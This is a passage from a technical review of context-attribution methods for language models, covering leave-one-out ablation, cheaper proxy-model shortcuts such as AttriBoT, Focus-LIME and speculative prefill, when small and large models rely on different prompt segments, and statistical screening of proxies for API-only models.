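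The choice of substitute made a noticeable difference, but these percentages don't measure faithfulness to GPT-4.1. The annotations identify the step that answers an auditor's question, while leave-one-out doesn't use the question and scores each step's effect on the whole action. In a related test, the agent ran on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model whose weights are public, so the researchers could also use the agent's own model for attribution. With the researchers' gradient-based method, the Granite model found the annotated sources more reliably than Qwen did, even though it reproduced the agent's actions less often. Accuracy on the annotations therefore doesn't measure how closely a substitute agrees with the agent's model.

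Their gradient-based method is another substitute that saves compute. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input token. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the tokens at once. It ranked the annotated source first for 57% of the questions with Granite and 54% with SmolLM3, but only 38% with Qwen, where leave-one-out did better. Part of its advantage over leave-one-out comes from using the text of the question, which leave-one-out did not use.

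### Shortlisting and re-scoring

A substitute's errors matter less if it is used only to choose which segments the target should score. In what Liu and colleagues call proxy model pruning, the substitute scores all n segments, and the researcher keeps the fraction α with the highest scores. The researcher then runs leave-one-out with the target model on a shorter prompt containing only these segments, and the target's scores replace the substitute's.

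To calculate the saving, let P be the number of parameters in the target and P′ the number in the substitute. Leave-one-out on n segments takes n runs, each over n − 1 segments. The speedup is therefore

P × n(n − 1) / (P′ × n(n − 1) + P × αn(αn − 1)).

For a prompt with 40 segments of equal length, suppose the researcher keeps a quarter of them. The costs in this table are the number of runs, times the segments in each run, times the parameters in billions:

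| Method | Cost of substitute's runs | Cost of target's runs | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 0 | 40 × 39 × 70 = 109,200 | 109,200 | 1 |
| 8B substitute, no re-scoring | 40 × 39 × 8 = 12,480 | 0 | 12,480 | 8.75 |
| 8B substitute, top 10 re-scored | 12,480 | 10 × 9 × 70 = 6,300 | 18,780 | 5.8 |
| 1B substitute, no re-scoring | 40 × 39 × 1 = 1,560 | 0 | 1,560 | 70 |
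| 1B substitute, top 10 re-scored | 1,560 | 6,300 | 7,860 | 13.9 |

Re-scoring takes only about 6% of the compute of exact leave-one-out, because the target performs a quarter as many runs on prompts that are a quarter as long. With an 8-billion-parameter substitute, re-scoring raises total compute by about half. With a 1-billion-parameter substitute, it accounts for most of the total, and even a substitute that used no compute would give a speedup of only about 17. The actual speedups are slightly below the formula's values, because both models also need a run with nothing removed from the prompt they are scoring. Those runs reduce the speedup from 5.8 to 5.5 with the larger substitute and from 13.9 to 12.7 with the smaller one.

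Re-scoring reduces the speedup less for longer prompts, as long as the shortlist stays the same length. With 400 segments and a shortlist of ten, the speedup is 8.7 times for the larger substitute and 67 times for the smaller one, close to the ratios of the parameter counts.

The main weakness of shortlisting is that the target never scores a segment that the proxy has dropped. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a shortlist of ten has a recall of 85%, so it misses 15% of the important segments however accurately the target scores the rest. In the six-segment example from the previous section, the proxy ranked the second most important segment, B, fourth. A shortlist of four would let the target correct that mistake, but a shortlist of three would exclude B.

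A longer shortlist catches more of these segments, but the gains shrink quickly. Liu and colleagues report 90% recall when their substitutes keep half of the segments. In the example with 40 segments, lengthening the shortlist from ten to twenty would cut the speedup with the 8-billion-parameter model from 5.8 to 2.8. Losing that much speed for about five more percentage points of recall is worthwhile only if missing a segment would have serious consequences.

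### What re-scoring measures

If K is the shortened prompt, the target's new score for segment s is

log p(R | Q, K) − log p(R | Q, K without s).

A passage's score in the shortened prompt can differ from its leave-one-out score in the full prompt, even though the target model calculates both. In the prompt that states the day of a meeting twice, each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0. If the substitute keeps only one copy, removing it from the shortened prompt also removes the answer, so that copy's score rises to 4. The new score may be more useful to someone looking for evidence, but it is a less accurate estimate of the full-prompt score.

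The error can also go the other way. In the earlier example, the answer requires two different facts, each with a leave-one-out score of 4. If the substitute drops one, the other has no effect in the shortened prompt, so re-scoring gives it a 0.

To look for a missing necessary fact, the researcher can compare the log-probability of R given the full prompt with its log-probability given the shortened prompt. The first is already known, and re-scoring requires the second. If the second is much lower, the substitute has dropped something that the response depends on. The check doesn't help with duplicates, because the log-probability stays the same when the substitute drops one of two copies. It can also miss a necessary fact if the substitute has dropped a segment that made the response less likely, since the two effects can cancel out.

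Alternatively, the researcher can start from the full prompt and remove the shortlisted segments one at a time. This gives exact leave-one-out scores for those segments but takes longer, because each of the target's ten runs covers 39 segments instead of nine. In the 40-segment example, the speedup falls to 2.7 with the 8-billion-parameter substitute and 3.8 with the 1-billion-parameter one.

### Saving runs and computation without a proxy

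AttriBoT also includes two shortcuts that work on the target model alone. One is caching, which reuses stored results and makes leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster in practice. Caching saves more time when the removed segment comes later in the text, because the model can reuse only its results for what comes before that segment. If the researcher removes the last of 40 sentences, for example, the model can reuse its results for the first 39. Liu and colleagues recommend always using caching because it barely changes the scores.

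The other shortcut, which Liu and colleagues call hierarchical attribution, is to search paragraphs before individual sentences. The researcher removes each paragraph in turn, joins the few with the highest scores into a shorter prompt, and runs leave-one-out on its sentences. For a prompt with ten paragraphs of four sentences each, removing one paragraph at a time takes ten runs over 36 sentences each. If the researcher keeps two paragraphs, scoring their eight sentences takes eight more runs over seven sentences each. The model processes 10 × 36 + 8 × 7 = 416 sentences in total, compared with 40 × 39 = 1,560 for exact leave-one-out, so the speedup is 3.75. For long prompts, the speedup approaches the number of sentences in each paragraph.

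Paragraph-first search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails when sentences duplicate each other. If both sentences that give the meeting day are in one paragraph, that paragraph scores 4 and is kept, but each sentence scores 0 in the second round. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0 and the search may discard both. Paragraph-first search also rescores sentences in a shortened prompt, so its scores can differ from leave-one-out scores in the same ways as scores from a substitute's shortlist.

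TracLLM (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is another search method that reduces the number of runs needed for long prompts. The AttnTrace team reports that its method, which uses the model's attention instead, is over 15 times faster.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that none of these shortcuts guarantees accuracy. They propose an algorithm that does, provided the model satisfies a condition they call stability. They first replace each token's mask entry with a continuous weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed). They then write the model's output as a Taylor series, a sum of linear, squared and higher-order terms in these weights. The model is stable if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough.

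The gradient gives the linear terms for every token at once. For the higher-order terms, the algorithm measures how the gradient changes when all the weights move together in a random direction, and averages the results over many directions. It also estimates how large the error could be for each token, and computes the scores directly where the error may be too large. If the output is stable, the algorithm brings every estimate to within an error proportional to ε using a number of model evaluations proportional to

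√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

The number of evaluations does not depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the error slightly more than doubles it. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The practical value of this result is less clear. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes gradients and several orders of derivatives, and the researcher needs access to the model's weights. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where the coefficients shrank in a way consistent with stability. The algorithm removes a token by suppressing attention to it instead of deleting it, so the guarantee applies to that kind of removal.

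### What the speedup of over 300 times includes

Liu and colleagues state that AttriBoT can be more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out when it combines caching, paragraph-first search and a substitute model. For the prompt with ten paragraphs of four sentences, a 1-billion-parameter substitute would give a speedup of 70. Paragraph-first search would multiply this by 3.75, and caching by about 1.6, for a total speedup of 420. With an 8-billion-parameter substitute, the total would be only about 53.

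This rough calculation suggests that the largest speedups are possible only with very small substitutes, which are also the least accurate, and only if the target does not re-score a shortlist. For the Llama models, shortlisting can give a speedup of at most 70x, or 140x if caching halves the work. Actual times will differ from these estimates because Liu and colleagues measured GPU-seconds and had to spread the large models over several GPUs.

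At its fastest, AttriBoT took about a thirtieth of the time the target model took to write its response. On HotpotQA, where writing a response took 18 GPU-seconds on average, that would be about 0.6 GPU-seconds. At this speed, a service could attribute every response it produced.

Most users don't need to go that far. When only a small part of the context is relevant to a task, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences. They also report that when a substitute model is combined with paragraph-first search, the total loss is not the sum of the two separate losses. If the text has no paragraphs, they suggest grouping about ten sentences at a time.

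### Narrowing a long document to individual words

The methods so far score sentences or paragraphs, but an auditor checking a contract may want to know which words in a clause led the model to its answer. Scoring individual words is much harder in a long document. LIME, for example, masks words at random and fits a linear model to the results, with one weight per word. A 6,000-word contract therefore has 6,000 weights, and a typical sample of 1,000 runs is far too small to estimate them reliably.

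*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute model to reduce the number of words that have to be tested on the target model. It first runs LIME on the substitute to score whole paragraphs. It keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs, splits them into sentences and scores those with the substitute, continuing until the remaining text is short enough. The target model then runs on versions of this text in which each word has an even chance of being removed. A linear model fitted to these runs gives the final score for each word.

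Unlike AttriBoT's shortlisting, Focus-LIME leaves the rest of the document in place during the target's runs, so the word scores describe the target's behaviour on nearly the full prompt. The method reduces the number of runs, but each run still has to process the entire document.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as targets. They deleted the top-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. These are the results for the contracts:

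| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on the target, 1,000 samples | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen substitute, 10,000 samples | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME without a substitute | 0.489 | 0.535 |
| Focus-LIME with the Qwen substitute | 0.481 | 0.524 |

The version without a substitute appears to use the target to narrow the text. According to one description in the paper, it skips that step, but that would make it ordinary LIME, which scored zero. If it does use the target, the gain comes from narrowing the text, and the substitute makes this cheaper with almost no loss. Using the substitute for everything failed even with ten times as many samples.

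However, a deletion test only shows that the selected words mattered to the target. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't compare their scores with direct ablation, so their results don't show how often the substitute discarded a passage that the target relied on. The small difference between the last two rows suggests that this was uncommon on these questions, or that the substitute usually kept enough important text that deleting it changed the answer.

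Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested narrowing on film reviews averaging 228 words, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target. Starting from the full review, they fixed the least important word in place at each step, then compared the best resulting explanation with the original. The average fall in probability was 11.4% larger with the best explanation, and 32.2% larger when they deleted only ten words. These gains are probably too optimistic, because they chose the best stopping point using the same deletion measure that they report. The original explanation was also one of the candidates, so the result could not have been worse. A fairer test would choose the stopping point on one set of reviews and measure the gain on another.

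## When a small and a large model rely on different parts of the prompt

A substitute model can be much worse than the target at a task and still give correct attribution scores, as long as the gap between the two models' log-probabilities stays the same when a segment is removed from the prompt.

### The error in a substitute's score

Let d(C) be the substitute's log-probability of the target's response, given the full context C, minus the target's:

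d(C) = log p′(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C)

For a segment s, subtracting the target's leave-one-out score from the substitute's leaves

error = d(C) − d(C without s).

The score is exact whenever the gap is the same with and without s, however wide the gap is.

These invented log-probabilities show one case where the condition holds and two where it fails:

| Case | Target with s | Target without s | True score | Substitute with s | Substitute without s | Substitute's score |
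|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models rely on the sentence | −1.0 | −6.0 | 5.0 | −8.0 | −13.0 | 5.0 |
| Only the target has memorised the answer | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −7.0 | 5.0 |
| Only the target can use the sentence | −1.0 | −6.0 | 5.0 | −8.0 | −8.2 | 0.2 |

When the target model has memorised the answer, removing the prompt sentence that contains it makes the response only about 1.6 times less likely. The small model has to read the answer in the prompt, so removing the sentence makes the response about 150 times less likely for that model. The sentence therefore scores 5.0 with the small model but 0.5 with the target. An auditor who trusted the small model's score would conclude that the answer came from the prompt, although the target could have produced it without the sentence.

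The opposite error occurs when only the large model can use a sentence, perhaps because the answer takes several steps of inference. Attribution through the small model then assigns almost no importance to that sentence, even though the large model depends on it.

Two models can agree closely on the full prompt and still produce either error. They differ by only 1.0 on the full prompt in the memorisation example, but by 7.0 in the example where the score is exact. The full-prompt gap doesn't affect how segments are ranked, because it contributes equally to every segment's error and cancels out when two segments are compared. Errors in the ranking come only from how the models differ on the ablated prompts.

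The same reasoning applies to Shapley and Banzhaf values. Both are weighted sums of the value function, so the error in a segment's Shapley value is the Shapley value of d.

### Facts that the large model has memorised

Larger models recall more facts, so the memorisation error should be common when a prompt contains widely known information. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Without any supporting text, the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 28% of the factual questions correctly, and the one with 14 billion answered 64%. So at least 36% of the questions were ones that the larger model could answer from memory and the smaller one could not. If a prompt supplies the answer to such a question, attributions from the smaller model are likely to overstate how much the larger one needed it.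 Trinh and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single model, whose attribution scores fell after they fine-tuned it on some of the passages.

In their main experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement that conflicted with memorised knowledge, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer, Warsaw in this example, more often. The Spearman correlation between model size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53.

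Besides size, post-training and prompt wording also affected the rate of memorised answers. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, raised the rate by 21 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. Wording had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended with a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. A substitute that matches the target under one prompt template may therefore not match it under another.

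These experiments count how often a model gives each answer and don't measure attribution scores. One comes close to an ablation, except that it adds an irrelevant segment instead of removing one. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose by 64 points in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and fell by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose by 16 points in the version without post-training and fell by 28 points in the post-trained version. A leave-one-out test of the plant-cell passage would probably give scores of opposite sign for these two versions of the model.

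*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between what a model has memorised and what is in its prompt have little effect on tasks that require little knowledge, but substantially reduce performance on knowledge-intensive ones. A proxy model should therefore be safer for extracting a figure from a private contract than for answering a general-knowledge question with Wikipedia articles in the prompt.

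This problem may be worse with longer prompts. According to *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), models rely more on memory as the context gets longer, at least when memory and context conflict. AttriBoT's accuracy figures come from fairly short prompts, so they may not hold for longer ones.

Some evidence also suggests that models balance context and memory in a similar way when the two agree. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) found in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* that nine widely used models all drew about 70% of their knowledge from the context and 30% from memory. But two models can draw the same share from the context while relying on different sentences in it.

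### Worked examples with flipped labels

Prompts often include worked examples, each with an input and its label. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels, so that a positive film review was marked "negative" and vice versa. They checked whether each model followed the flipped labels or the ordinary meaning of the words.

When the labels on the examples in a prompt were flipped, small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meaning, while large models often followed the examples. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. Using a small model as a proxy for such a model would therefore underestimate how much the labels affect its output.

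Later results are less clear-cut. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the example labels were right and 47.4% when they were flipped. The flipped labels clearly affected this model, though it didn't follow them consistently. Krishna Kumar also reports that the rate at which models override the meaning of a label is exactly zero, but this is true by definition, because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

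*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. Whether a model follows flipped labels also depends on its training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning that makes models treat labels as arbitrary symbols. At every size tested, these models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did.

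*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) has the most useful measurements for attribution, because it uses log-probabilities and compares four sizes of one model family. Each prompt has twelve examples labelled with ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food", either correctly or with the two words swapped. The margin is the log-probability of the label the examples call for, minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the margins for correct and swapped labels measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half their difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words.

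| Qwen3 base model | Margin, correct labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Part following the examples | Part following word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the examples grows faster. Swapping the labels changes the log-odds of a fixed answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities) by twice that part, which is 2.1 for the smallest model and 7.8 for the largest. Using the smallest model as a proxy for the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore underestimate the combined effect of the labels by a factor of about 3.6.

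The harm depends on what the researcher wants to compare. If the substitute underestimates all twelve examples by the same factor, it still ranks them correctly against one another. But if it scores an instruction elsewhere in the prompt accurately, it will score the examples too low relative to that instruction.

Post-training has about as large an effect as model size here. Both parts are roughly 2.5 times larger in the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model than in its base version. The base model would therefore be a poor substitute for the tuned one when judging the size of an effect, even though they have the same architecture and number of parameters.

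Gao and Gao also provide some of the best evidence that models process examples in similar ways. They found the same types of attention heads processing the examples at all four sizes, and in Llama and SmolLM3 models with 3 billion parameters. However, the strength of each part varied. When no label appeared twice among the examples, Llama 3.2 3B still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts, but Qwen3-4B did so on only 10%. Removing an example could therefore affect the Qwen model much more than the Llama one if no label repeats among the remaining examples.

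*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) presents a theoretical analysis in which small models concentrate on the most important features of the input, while larger ones use more features and are more easily distracted. If this holds for long prompts, a small proxy would find the main evidence but miss less relevant text that also influenced the target model.

A single correction for model size can't fix these errors, because larger models depend more on the prompt in the flipped-label experiments but less on it in the experiments with false statements about capitals. This is probably because every model has learned what "positive" means, whereas many small models have never learned the facts that contradict the prompt.

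### Long chains of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, and the substitute's error adds up over all of them. Suppose removing a segment changes the gap between the models by 0.01 at each of 2,000 tokens. If all the changes have the same sign, the error is 20. If the signs are random and independent, the changes mostly cancel and the typical error is 0.01 × √2,000, or about 0.45. Small differences in how the models use a segment can therefore add up to an error much larger than its true score, but only if they are consistent across the response.

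Scoring only the final answer avoids most of this sum, but the target's reasoning stays in place while the researcher removes parts of the prompt. That reasoning usually contains everything needed for the answer, so both models can copy the conclusion from it. A sentence in the prompt may then score near zero under both models, even if it shaped the reasoning.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether small and large models follow the same reasoning. It studies the tokens at which a model's solution to a maths problem starts to fail. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B the same partial solution, up to the point where one model failed, and checked how the other ranked the failing token.

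For failures the paper classes as deterministic, the other model also ranked the token first in all but two cases. The models agreed less often on the uncertain failures. The larger model did not rank the smaller model's failing token first in 24 of 52 cases, and the smaller model did not rank the larger model's first in 10 of 33. A proxy may therefore be least reliable at the steps where the target model is itself uncertain, which are often the ones an auditor wants to explain.

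Still, the experiment compares the two models' predictions when both are given an intact solution. A direct test would remove the same passage or reasoning step for both models and compare the effects. No one appears to have published such a test for long chains of reasoning.

### Small models that choose what a large model reads

Engineers already use small models to select which parts of a prompt a large model should process. They do this to shorten the wait for the first token, since a large model is slow to process a long prompt.

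In *Speculative Prefill*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) use Llama 3.1 8B to choose tokens for Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The small model processes the whole prompt and can also generate a few tokens. The method scores each prompt token by the attention it receives from the last prompt token and any generated tokens. It takes the highest value across all heads and layers, then averages over the tokens the attention comes from. It keeps the chunks of text with the highest average scores, and the large model processes only those.

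On question answering and tasks with worked examples, the 405-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy with only 10% of the prompt's tokens. Summaries got worse as the method removed more text, which is expected when most of a document matters.

The approach also works when the two models come from different families, although the results are uneven. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (Upasani, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach largely retains 90–100% of full-prompt performance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.3% with full prompts on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. With 6% of the text, it scored 54.1% when Llama 3.1 8B chose the text and 47.9% when Qwen3-1.7B did. With 3% chosen by Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 45.9%, or 79% of its full-prompt score. Upasani and colleagues attribute the smaller Qwen model's weaker results to its shorter context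 window, so model size may not be the main cause.

Some of the successes are weak evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama target scored 31.2% on the same test with either the full prompt or half of it. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

More importantly, these experiments measure task accuracy, not attribution. If the target answers correctly from the shortened prompt, the small model has found enough text to support the answer. But the target may have used a different copy of the same information in the full prompt, or relied on memory with both prompts.

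Accuracy can even improve because the small model missed text that influenced the target. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that some prompts gave better results after they dropped part of the text, which they suggest was distracting. If removing a passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, that passage helped cause the wrong answer. Attribution should therefore give it a high score, even though a method for shortening prompts improves accuracy by removing it.

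LLMLingua, an earlier method, uses an auxiliary model to remove less informative parts of the prompt. Being useful for shortening prompts doesn't mean it is accurate for attribution, because a predictable phrase can still determine the response. *CLAA* (2026) comes closer to testing attribution. It compares token rankings with a reference ranking based on how strongly the tokens of the model's completed answer attend to the prompt. But this doesn't measure how removing text would change the answer.

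### Why similar answers are not enough

A small model will probably resemble a large one from the same family, because they usually share an architecture and much of their training data, and developers distil some small models from larger ones. Even models from different companies often behave alike. Liu, Yu and colleagues say this similarity motivated their proxy method, citing work such as *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues (2025).

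Two models that give similar answers to the same complete prompts may still respond differently when some of the text is removed. Distillation also doesn't ensure that they will respond alike without the evidence if the training prompts always contain it, even though it brings the models' outputs closer on those prompts.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a model whose legal advice is sensitive to the name of the person in the question, although the name should be irrelevant. A smaller model could give the same advice without being sensitive to the name. An auditor who used the smaller model as a substitute would see matching answers and miss the sensitivity.

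Research on training data provides a rough comparison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ranked training examples by their influence on four models. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 models shared only 41.5% of their most influential examples. Influence during training differs from the effect of removing text from a prompt, but this is another case in which models from the same family depend on noticeably different material.

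Liu, Yu and colleagues caution that the similarity is not guaranteed for every input, so they check whether the two models agree before using a proxy. The strongest direct evidence, AttriBoT's correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, comes from Llama models released in 2024. No published study appears to compare ablation scores between a small and a large model both released in 2026. Newer models differ in their post-training and often write long chains of reasoning, so there is no good reason to assume that those correlations hold for them.

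## Testing a proxy before using it on a model behind an API

Many leading models are available only through an API, a paid interface that takes a prompt and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A user can't look inside such a model, but can pay for a limited number of ablation runs and use them to test a proxy. Liu, Yu and colleagues call their version screen-and-apply. They compare a small model's explanations with the target model's on a sample of inputs. If the small model passes, they use its explanations for every later input on which both models give the same answer, and the target's explanations for the rest.

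### How LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model

The explanations come from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which need only a model's outputs. LIME removes words at random and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

The fit gives more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, which applies LIME to whole sentences, uses a weight of exp(−d²/0.25²), where d is 1 minus the square root of the share of sentences kept. An altered prompt with half of the original sentences gets a weight of about 0.25, and one with a quarter gets 0.02.

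Kernel SHAP follows the same steps but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. It gives the most weight to altered prompts that keep nearly all or almost none of the original prompt.

For each of the 1,000 altered versions of a film review, Liu, Yu and colleagues read the probability that the first token of the answer is "positive" and the probability that it is "negative", then rescale the two to add up to 1. They do the same with the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions.

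The method saves money by sending the altered prompts to a small model instead of the target. The proxy is then a linear surrogate fitted to the small model's runs, so it has two sources of error. The small model may respond differently from the target, and the linear fit may describe even the small model poorly.

They measure accuracy by fidelity, the share of altered prompts for which the linear model predicts the target's label. Suppose the fitted probability of "positive" is 0.4, plus 0.5 if the word "wonderful" remains and minus 0.3 if "dull" remains. For an altered review that keeps only "dull", the linear model predicts 0.1, which counts as "negative". The explanation is right if the target also answers "negative". Fidelity therefore doesn't compare the attribution scores with the results of direct ablation.

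### Testing on a sample of inputs

For each sampled input, the researcher runs LIME or Kernel SHAP on both models and calculates

d = (fidelity of the proxy's explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the target's own explanation).

Both fidelities are measured against the target's labels. If d is positive, the proxy's explanation is at least 90% as good as the target's own by this measure. The sample includes only inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

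After each new input, the researcher computes a 99% confidence interval for the mean of d:

d̄ ± t × s/√n,

where d̄ is the average of the n differences so far, s is their standard deviation and t is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The proxy passes as soon as the whole interval is above zero and fails as soon as it is all below. Otherwise, the researcher adds another input. A proxy that is still undecided after 50 inputs fails.

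For example, suppose the target's own explanations have a fidelity of 0.90, which puts the pass mark at 0.81, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a proxy averages 0.87, the mean difference is 0.06. After eight inputs the interval is 0.06 ± 0.062, which includes zero. After nine it is 0.06 ± 0.056, which excludes zero, so the proxy passes. A proxy that averages 0.82 also meets the 90% standard, but after 50 inputs its interval is 0.01 ± 0.019, which includes zero, so it fails.

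Liu, Yu and colleagues checked each of the test's decisions against the proxy's fidelity on the full dataset. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed met the standard, and the few that didn't still averaged more than 89% of the target's fidelity. But the test also rejected some good proxies. Of those that met the standard, it passed only 76% to 80% with LIME, compared with 96% to 97% with Kernel SHAP.

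Rejecting a good proxy does little harm if another one passes, and at least one small model passed for each target. Testing several candidates is also fairly cheap, because the researcher can reuse the target's stored outputs for every candidate.

However, the stated confidence level is too high. It applies to an interval checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance, whereas this procedure checks after every input. A proxy exactly at the pass mark has a 0.5% chance of passing a single check by luck. With up to 49 checks, its chance of passing at least one rises to roughly 5% if the differences are normally distributed. An interval designed for repeated checks would correct this but would need more samples.

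Precision depends on which candidates are in the test, so the high precision doesn't show that repeated checking is harmless. The smallest Qwen model, for instance, explained GPT-4o's labels on film reviews so badly that any reasonable test would reject it. Proxies just below the pass mark are harder to judge, although wrongly accepting one reduces accuracy the least.

### Checking each input and falling back to the target

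Even a proxy that passes the test can be wrong about a particular input. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore compare the two models' answers on each new input and use the proxy's explanation only if they match. This takes one query to the target, which the user needs anyway to get the answer being explained.

They give two reasons for checking that the two models' answers match. First, LIME explains the prediction of the model it is run on, so if the small model answers "positive" and the target answers "negative", the explanation is for an answer the target didn't give. Second, disagreement suggests that the models respond differently to similar inputs. AttriBoT avoids the first problem by having its proxy model score the target's response, so the models' answers don't need to match.

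The check helped substantially on harder questions. On high-school chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, LIME explanations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers to the altered prompts 58.6% of the time. The rate rose to 73.4% on questions where both models gave the same answer to the original prompt.

But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as the previous section explained. *Surrogate Fidelity* concludes that matching predictions alone do not justify applying findings about an open model's internal workings to a closed one. The same caution seems right for attribution scores, since the models in that paper's leave-one-out experiment often disagreed about which sentence was most important.

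A match is also harder to define for free text, because two models can word the same answer differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues include 200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and ask for answers of up to ten words. Their cost figures imply that GPT-4o had to take over on fewer than 10% of these questions, so the check almost certainly did not require identical wording.

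### What determines the saving

Let N be the number of inputs to explain, a the share on which the models agree, c the cost of a proxy explanation as a fraction of the cost of a target explanation, and n the number of inputs in the screening sample. The cost reduction ratio is then

N / (N × a × c + N × (1 − a) + n × (1 + c)).

The terms in the denominator are the cost of the proxy's explanations, the cost of the target's explanations where the models disagree, and the cost of the screening test, which needs explanations from both models.

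Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the proxy and the target agree on 92% of them, a proxy explanation costs 5% as much as a target explanation, and the screening test uses 30 samples. Measured in target explanations, the proxy's explanations cost 46, explaining the remaining 80 inputs with the target costs 80, and the test costs 31.5. The total is 157.5 instead of 1,000, so the method is 6.3 times cheaper.

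Making the proxy free would raise this only to about 9, because the target would still have to explain 110 inputs. Agreement between the models matters more than the proxy's price:

| Inputs on which the models agree | Ratio with a proxy cost of 0.05 | Ratio with a free proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 92% | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 11.0 | 25.0 |

The number of inputs also matters. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the same 30 screening samples would account for most of the total, and the ratio at 92% agreement would fall from 6.3 to 2.3. The method therefore suits a user with a large set of similar prompts better than one who wants to understand a single surprising answer.

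### Results for twelve models

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. They treated models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card as possible proxies and the others as targets. These are the cost reduction ratios for GPT-4o with LIME:

| Task | Inputs | Average over proxies that passed | Best proxy, through an API | Best proxy, run locally |
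|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 2,210 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1,321 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 200 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |

The figures for Kernel SHAP were 7.3, 8.2 and 11.1, nearly the same on the first two tasks and somewhat higher on the third.

The ratios for local proxies appear to leave out the cost of local computing. On Natural Questions, the unrounded ratio of 10.53 is 200 divided by 19, so the only cost counted was that of 19 explanations by GPT-4o. On MMLU, the ratio corresponds to 235 explanations by GPT-4o, or 18% of the questions. The saving is smallest on MMLU, probably because small models get more of these questions wrong and so disagree with GPT-4o more often.

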